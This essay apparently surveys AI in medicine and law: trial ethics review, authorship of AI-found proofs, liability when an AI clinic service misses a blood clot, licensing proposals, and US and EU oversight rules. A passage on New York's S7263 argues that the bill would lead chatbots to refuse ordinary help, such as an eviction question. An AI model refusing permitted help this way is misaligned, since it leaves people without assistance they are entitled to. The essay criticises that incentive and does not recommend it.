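Ethics review depends more on skill, and people sometimes do it badly. In 2006, a British regulator and an ethics committee approved the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, but all six healthy men who received it suffered organ failure. An AI that predicted the reaction would have protected them better than the reviewers did. That is a good reason to add AI to ethics reviews, but the committee should stay at least until researchers have compared the AI's predictions with what happens to people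 in trials.

Software can more safely help decide to stop a trial than to continue one. If a participant's liver test crosses an agreed limit, a system could pause her doses at once and call the doctor, who can restart them the next day. If software wrongly continued the doses, the damage might be permanent.

All this takes time that someone with lung fibrosis may not have. A patient who cannot join a trial can sometimes get an unapproved drug through her doctor, which is called compassionate use. AI could help most with rare diseases, where companies have had little reason to look for a drug and patients may have nothing else to try. But one patient's recovery would not show that the drug worked, so the next patient would still benefit from a trial.

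### Who can be an author?

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, the conference limits each author to five submissions and makes submissions public with their authors' names. Researchers may use AI but must disclose substantive use. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper.

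One author also has to appear in a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct proof of a famous conjecture because nobody can present it. This makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from speakers and ask them questions, but it would be a bad way to decide which proofs to believe. The rules have not kept the number of papers down either. The public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without the limit.

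Some mathematicians want authors to understand a proof before they release it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had not waited. But waiting would have kept a correct proof from everyone who might help to explain it. Doctors have never insisted on fully understanding a treatment before using it. They recommended aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

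Understanding a solution is still valuable when AI finds it. Impagliazzo told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he would have preferred a human to disprove his hypothesis, because a person can share the thinking behind a solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. He now expects AI to do most of the solving and people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

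Journals exclude AI from authorship, however much it contributed, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires each author to be accountable for the work and concludes that a chatbot cannot be an author. Companies that publish their own papers don't have to follow this rule. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of algebraic computation, and credited a Claude model as its author.

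The 3-SAT paper handles this better. It names Anthropic as the author, states separately that a model found the algorithm, and carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". A list of human names would have made it less clear who discovered the result and who takes responsibility for it.

In mathematics, it does little harm if no human author can answer for every step, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check. But a reader of a drug trial cannot repeat it herself, so she depends on someone who can confirm that the patients existed and consented, and who can produce the records if she doubts the results.

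## Who answers for the harm, and what does the law reserve to people?

A woman with a swollen calf consults her clinic's AI service. The system identifies a muscle strain as the probable cause but recommends an ultrasound scan in case she has a blood clot. Her health insurer's software denies coverage for the scan. The AI then advises rest, and a clinic doctor approves this plan along with 200 others that day. Four days later a clot reaches her lungs. She survives but can no longer work, and her losses come to $1 million.

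In the United States she could try to claim against four parties:

| Defendant | What she would argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | His approval fell below the standard of care | Other doctors might also have accepted the plan |
| Clinic | It chose or supervised the system carelessly | She has to find a careless person, because software is not an employee |
| Developer | The software was a defective product | One wrong answer does not prove a defect |
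| Health insurer | It wrongly refused the scan | Federal law may limit her to the price of the scan |

The doctor is the easiest person to sue, because he has malpractice insurance and his name is on the plan. He may also take more of the blame than he deserves, as Elish warned. If the clinic had let the AI act alone, the malpractice claim against him would largely disappear, because American courts usually let someone sue a doctor for malpractice only if he had taken her on as a patient.

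An employer automatically answers for its employees' negligence, but not for its software's mistakes. The woman would have to show that someone at the clinic was careless, perhaps by giving one doctor 200 plans to approve. Courts may still have little sympathy for an organisation that blames its software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. California legislators have taken a similar view of AI in medicine. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) concludes that hospitals and clinics there, as well as AI developers, will have to answer for AI used at the bedside.

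A developer can be liable for a defective product, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies let her argue that its app was a product, but the parties settled before trial. Even if the court in the woman's case treats the software as a product, she would need an expert to show that a reasonable alternative design would have caught her clot, since every system and every doctor misses some. The developer holds most of the evidence.

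Her weakest claim may be against the insurer, although its refusal did the most damage. If she has insurance through an employer, federal benefits law usually overrides state lawsuits over refused care, as the US Supreme Court held in Aetna Health v. Davila (2004). She can then generally recover only the value of the refused benefit, or about $400 if the scan would have cost $400.

Suppose a jury awards an injured patient $1 million and assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the clinic, 40 per cent to the software developer and 10 per cent to the doctor. In some states, she can collect the full amount from any one of them. In others, each pays only its own share, so she loses $400,000 if the developer has gone bankrupt. Contracts can also change who finally pays, as when software vendors require clinics to reimburse them for patients' claims. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical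 AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants to curb these clauses.

### Disciplining a doctor and fining a company

Compensation helps an injured patient but may do little to protect the next one, which professional discipline is meant to do. A licensing board can stop a doctor from practising before anyone is hurt, and the doctor cannot pass that penalty on to anyone else.

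A company pays a fine out of its revenue, and the executive who launched a faulty system may lose nothing. An Illinois law on AI therapy sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Suppose an illegal therapy app has 50,000 users who each pay $10 a month. It takes in $6 million a year, so a single $10,000 fine is less than a day's revenue. But if the state treats 1,000 conversations as separate violations, the fine could reach $10 million and close the business.

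Regulators can protect more patients by suspending an AI service than by suspending one doctor, because the suspension covers everyone the service would have treated. It is harder to stop the service's executives from starting another company with a clean record. To deal with this problem in banking, Britain has since 2016 required each large bank to name the senior managers responsible for its main activities, and regulators can fine or ban them personally. A state could likewise require an AI company to name the person who approves each new version of its system, and ban that person from the industry for approving one recklessly.

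Azra Bihorac, a doctor who writes the blog Nonalgorithmic, would probably not be satisfied. Her post *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts a company with a physician, who can be asked to explain a choice. The executive could explain why she released the system, but perhaps not why it recommended rest instead when the insurer refused the scan. That is a loss, though a doctor who approved 200 plans in a day could not explain such a choice either.

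### Is there a responsibility gap?

When a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that the makers of such a machine cannot fully control or foresee what it will do. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.

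This is less troubling once we ask what the developer could foresee. If tests showed that the system missed two clots in every 1,000 patients with leg pain, the developer and the clinic that bought it knew it would fail someone, even if they could not have known it would fail this particular woman. They are responsible for accepting that error rate, which may have been a good decision if doctors miss four in every 1,000.

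A gap in responsibility remains when a properly tested system fails in a way that nobody could have expected. Medicine already has harms like this. A patient with no known allergies can die from her first dose of an antibiotic, and her family may accept that nobody was at fault, but they may be less forgiving of a machine. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will still want to punish someone when a robot causes harm, and may pick a scapegoat.

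It is also hard to assign responsibility in the woman's case, for reasons that have little to do with machine learning. The AI was right to recommend a scan, the insurer did not stop her from paying for one herself, and the doctor saw a common complaint and gave a common treatment. Each has a partial excuse, yet together they left a clot untreated. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. An organisation can reduce the problem by making one person responsible, such as a named nurse who must follow up every refused scan. If nobody followed up, it would then be clear who had failed.

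People also want more than blame after an injury. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame from three other kinds of responsibility: being able to explain a decision to those affected, answering to the public, and feeling obliged to prevent the next harm. Each needs a different remedy. The woman might accept that nobody was wicked and still want to know why the plan changed from a scan to rest.

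### Could insurance and strict liability close it?

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were careless. If it applied to AI services, the woman would not need to work out who at the clinic should have noticed what. The European Union is moving in this direction with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. However, the directive covers injury and damaged property but not purely financial loss, so someone who missed a deadline to sue because of bad AI advice would get nothing under it.

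Strict liability is also harder to apply to advice than to a dangerous activity. When a quarry's explosives break a neighbour's windows, the cause is clear. But the woman already had a clot when she consulted the AI, so to decide whether the AI harmed her, a court has to ask what a good system would have advised. That is close to asking whether someone was negligent. The European directive still raises this question because a claimant has to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect when proving one would be excessively difficult.

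If strict liability applied only to AI, it could also push patients towards more dangerous care. Suppose that in 100,000 consultations an AI service seriously injures 10 people and doctors injure 20, and that each injury costs $1 million. The AI company pays for every injury, which adds $100 to the cost of a consultation. Doctors pay only when a patient proves negligence. If one in ten injured patients succeeds, that adds $20. The AI is twice as safe but has five times the liability cost, and some people who could have afforded it will go without care. Applying the same rule to doctors would remove this bias, but it would raise their liability cost from $20 to $200 per consultation.

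Insurance spreads those costs, but insurers rely on most claims being independent. One faulty software update can injure many patients in the same week. Some insurers are wary, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies.

A public fund can compensate injured patients without anyone having to sue. New Zealand has compensated people for injuries since 1974 whether or not anyone was at fault, and largely bars them from suing for compensation. Professional discipline is separate, so a doctor who pays the patient nothing can still lose his licence. But the scheme covers treatment given by registered health professionals or at their direction, so an injury from AI acting alone might fall outside it. A country that wanted such a scheme to cover care by AI acting alone would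 have to extend it, and could charge AI companies a levy to pay for this.

Insurance, strict liability or such a fund could therefore get the woman her $1 million, but none of them would give her an explanation or keep a reckless executive out of the industry.

### The Cicero Institute would license companies

Two American proposals from 2026 try to assign these duties before anyone is hurt. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including diagnosing and prescribing without a human supervising each case. The AI could not prescribe controlled substances. According to Nonalgorithmic, legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, but neither passed.

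The act would help the woman by making clear whom she could sue. When a licensed service treats a patient who reasonably relies on it, the company owes the patient the same kinds of duty as a human provider, including confidentiality and a proper standard of care. The company must also act solely in the patient's clinical interest, keep advertisements out of the consultation, and carry malpractice insurance that continues after the company closes.

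That insurance may be too small. The act gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example, though regulators are supposed to take the number of patients into account. If one faulty update injured 30 people as badly as the woman, $3 million would cover a tenth of their losses. The company must also post a bond of at least $50,000, which would barely help.

New companies would spend two years on a provisional licence. To get a full licence, a company would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The test is sensible, but companies would treat patients for two years before passing it. During this period the act would cap damages for pain and other non-economic losses, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Suppose a state sets the cap at $250,000. The woman might lose little, because most of her $1 million is for lost earnings.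 A retired patient with the same injury might have $50,000 in medical bills and $950,000 in damages for pain and disability, so her compensation would fall to $300,000.

The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, with an extra 30 for some ethics reviews. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Once companies were in the market, general rules restricting what AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. The board would have four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics and administration. Those four experts could block a safety rule that the other five members supported. The state official in charge could still suspend a dangerous company's licence without the board's approval.

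Investigators might struggle to find out what went wrong. The company has to keep a copy of each version of its system for two years so that officials can replay a decision, but the act exempts parts the company cannot access, such as a general-purpose language model from another developer. In many services, that model would be the part that made the mistake. Two years may also be too short, since the act requires malpractice cover to last a year longer than the period in which patients can sue.

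Each company with a supervised or autonomous service must appoint a doctor as medical director. Under the act, this doctor is not automatically liable for what the AI does, but there seems to be room for a claim that the director ran the safety checks carelessly. The wording is therefore narrower than Bihorac suggests in objecting that the act shields the director from the software's decisions.

The Cicero Institute's best argument is about access. Its summary of the case, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, points out that consumer apps already give medical advice with no insurance behind them, while patients wait months for specialists. The bill would let people with poor access to doctors use an AI service even where the state had limited it to certain places or numbers of patients. But to qualify, they would need a referral or statement from a licensed physician, so the exception would not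 help people who cannot get a doctor at all.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. Its pitch to industry, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, promises legal certainty for investors and new markets for start-ups. The bill's opponents have interests too. The AFT, a union that represents healthcare workers, warns in *Healthcare workers warn* that AI could take over work now done by licensed clinicians, some of whom are its members.

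### The AMA would authorise functions

The American Medical Association's framework of 13 October 2026 starts with a task rather than a company. Kallur's summary in the National Law Review lists its four questions: what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. An AI might be authorised to rule out clots in patients with leg pain but have no authority over chest pain. Its authority could grow with good evidence or shrink if its performance fell.

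Two weeks later the AMA explained how it would divide liability. Developers would answer for the AI's design, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. This would treat the woman's doctor fairly, since he could exercise very little judgment over 200 plans. But she might still have to prove whether the developer or the clinic was responsible. It would be simpler for her to claim all her damages from the clinic and leave the clinic to recover the developer's share.

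| | Cicero Institute's model act | AMA's framework and policies |
|---|---|---|
| What receives authority | A company | A defined function of an AI system |
| Evidence required | Human-level performance for a full licence | Evidence in proportion to the risk, with continued monitoring |
| Force | Law in any state that passes it | Voluntary guidance |
| Whom the injured woman could sue | The licensed company | Developer, clinic or doctor, depending on what each controlled |
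| Who stands to gain | AI companies and their investors | Doctors |

In November the AMA's delegates adopted firmer policies, including one that opposes licensing AI as a physician. The AMA headed its announcement "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Under this policy, no amount of evidence would earn an AI a physician's licence. The framework defines licensure as permission to work in a defined clinical role, which is different from a licence to practise medicine. The two positions are compatible if a physician's licence is partly a way of holding a person to account. They would conflict if the AMA used the November policy to oppose functions that an AI had been shown to perform safely.

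NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that, under another November policy, the AMA will seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that make vendors and manufacturers liable for defective tools. Making vendors and manufacturers liable is reasonable, but protecting doctors this way could create its own responsibility gap. If the AI had told the woman to go to hospital and her doctor had carelessly told her to ignore it, the software would not be defective and the doctor might be immune. Lawmakers could instead specify that disagreeing with AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, which would still let her sue the doctor for bad reasoning.

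The AMA has interests beyond protecting doctors' jobs. It earns royalties from the billing codes it owns, and it has proposed codes that would let hospitals charge for AI analyses with no physician involved at the time. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that nurses' organisations object, partly because bedside nurses still cannot bill separately for their own work.

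A national body could avoid fifty different sets of state rules. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, a researcher named Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would certify autonomous systems and charge developers for certification. The office would be separate from both the state medical boards and the states that companies choose, though its dependence on developers' fees would give it a reason to please them. The Federation of State Medical Boards has set up a group to advise on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no supervision, but states will not have to follow its advice.

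### Which functions have American states reserved?

KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites a count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed this year. Rules on health care fall into several types, and most do not ban autonomous care itself.

| Type of rule | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| False titles | California AB 489 | The same advice without the title |
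| Clinicians' judgment | California AB 1979 | AI recommendations that a clinician is free to reject |
| AI therapy | Illinois | Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |
| Insurers' decisions | California SB 1120 | Automatic approval of claims |
| Liability for advice | New York S7263, a bill | General information |

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving the care or advice. Pennsylvania has taken action against Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed medical professional. The Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay likewise concerned what the company claimed about its service. These measures protect people from deception. They don't protect someone who knows she is talking to software and receives dangerous advice, and she can't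 use a warning label to work out which advice is wrong.

California's AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, deals with pressure from employers. According to KFF, it requires health facilities to make sure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI. In the woman's case, regulators would need to determine whether the doctor could have ordered a scan without trouble from his managers. They would have to look at his workload as well as the clinic's written policies.

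States have gone further in therapy than in any other field to reserve the work itself for people. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and KFF counts at least five more states that did so in 2026, most of which require a licensed human to provide therapy. California's governor vetoed SB 903, another bill to restrict AI in mental health care. The Illinois law stops even licensed therapists from letting AI communicate with clients as part of their therapy, so it would probably rule out a service like Therabot, in which clinicians monitored the conversations. But a client can still talk about her depression with a general chatbot that never claims to offer therapy, so the ban may leave some people with a less supervised system. Requiring clinical monitoring would fit the evidence better.

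Laws on insurance have a sounder basis, because they apply only to harmful decisions. California's SB 1120, for example, leaves refusals on medical grounds to clinicians but still lets software approve a claim in seconds. An insurer loses $400 if software wrongly approves a scan, but a patient's health may be seriously harmed if it wrongly refuses one. Eight more states limited insurers' reliance on AI this year, KFF reports. In Texas, SB 815 lets the insurance department audit insurers' algorithms, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

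These laws have a large gap. Many big employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work. If the woman had such a plan, SB 1120 might not have applied to her scan.

New York's S7263 takes the broadest approach to advice. As introduced in 2025, the bill would make a chatbot's operator pay for harm caused by substantive advice that only a licensed person could lawfully give, in fields including medicine and law. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill would settle whether someone in Dela Torre's position could sue over ChatGPT's advice, which is a separate question from whether the insurer she sued can.

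The bill would also give companies a strong reason to refuse to help. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice by Friday, and she later loses her home. The chatbot's operator may have to pay if it helped her, but owes nothing if it refused. Liability for careless advice would be fairer to people who cannot afford a lawyer, because a company could protect itself by improving its answers.

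### Human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including emergency triage, many medical devices, and tools that help judges research and apply the law. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

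This does not require a person to approve each case. A hospital could let a triage system act immediately and have a nurse watch several patients' results, as long as she could intervene effectively. The act's introductory text says that judges' final decisions must remain human, but it only guides interpretation.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and courts, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but hospitals will have used many of these systems for years before the rules apply.

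Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a specific law authorizes it. Even when consent or a contract permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. So a patient can agree to treatment by AI alone, provided she has a real choice.

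The word "solely" could have let companies avoid the right by adding an employee who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a German credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rule might have covered Cigna's batches of denials despite its doctors' involvement, although no court has applied it to them. A human review requested afterwards would still have come too late for the woman once her clot had moved.

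### Could refusing AI become negligence?

All these rules guard against relying on AI too much, but a doctor could also face a claim for relying on it too little. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In an earlier experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had detected it.

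American courts usually judge doctors by what competent colleagues do, so a doctor who has no AI tool is fairly safe from liability while few colleagues use one. That protection may be weakening. The AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) found that 81 per cent of doctors used AI professionally, up from 38 per cent in 2023. But they used it mostly to summarise research and write notes, which does little to make AI diagnosis part of the standard of care.

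Courts can also decide that a whole profession's usual practice is not careful enough. In Helling v. Carey (1974), a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court still held her doctors liable, because the test was simple and harmless and would have detected it. Courts elsewhere have mostly not followed the decision. But if an AI check for clots were as cheap and reliable as the glaucoma test, a patient's lawyer could use the same argument against a clinic that didn't use it.

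That pressure could save lives if the AI is better, but it could also ruin the review that other laws require. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is wrong about a patient. Suppose also that he has a 10 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit if he follows the AI and it is wrong, because he can point to its recommendation, and a 30 per cent chance if he overrules it and it was right. His overall risk of losing is then 6 per cent if he follows the AI and 12 per cent if he overrules it. Whenever he puts the chance that the AI is wrong between 50 and 75 per cent, he is legally safer doing what he believes is worse for the patient.

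Immunity for every doctor who overrules AI would reverse this distortion and also protect careless doctors. Courts could instead judge a doctor's reasons by what he knew at the time, and tell jurors how often the AI raises false alarms. A doctor who had no reason for overruling the AI would then have no defence, but one who wrote "calf pain began after a kick, no swelling" would have a defence even if he turned out to be wrong.
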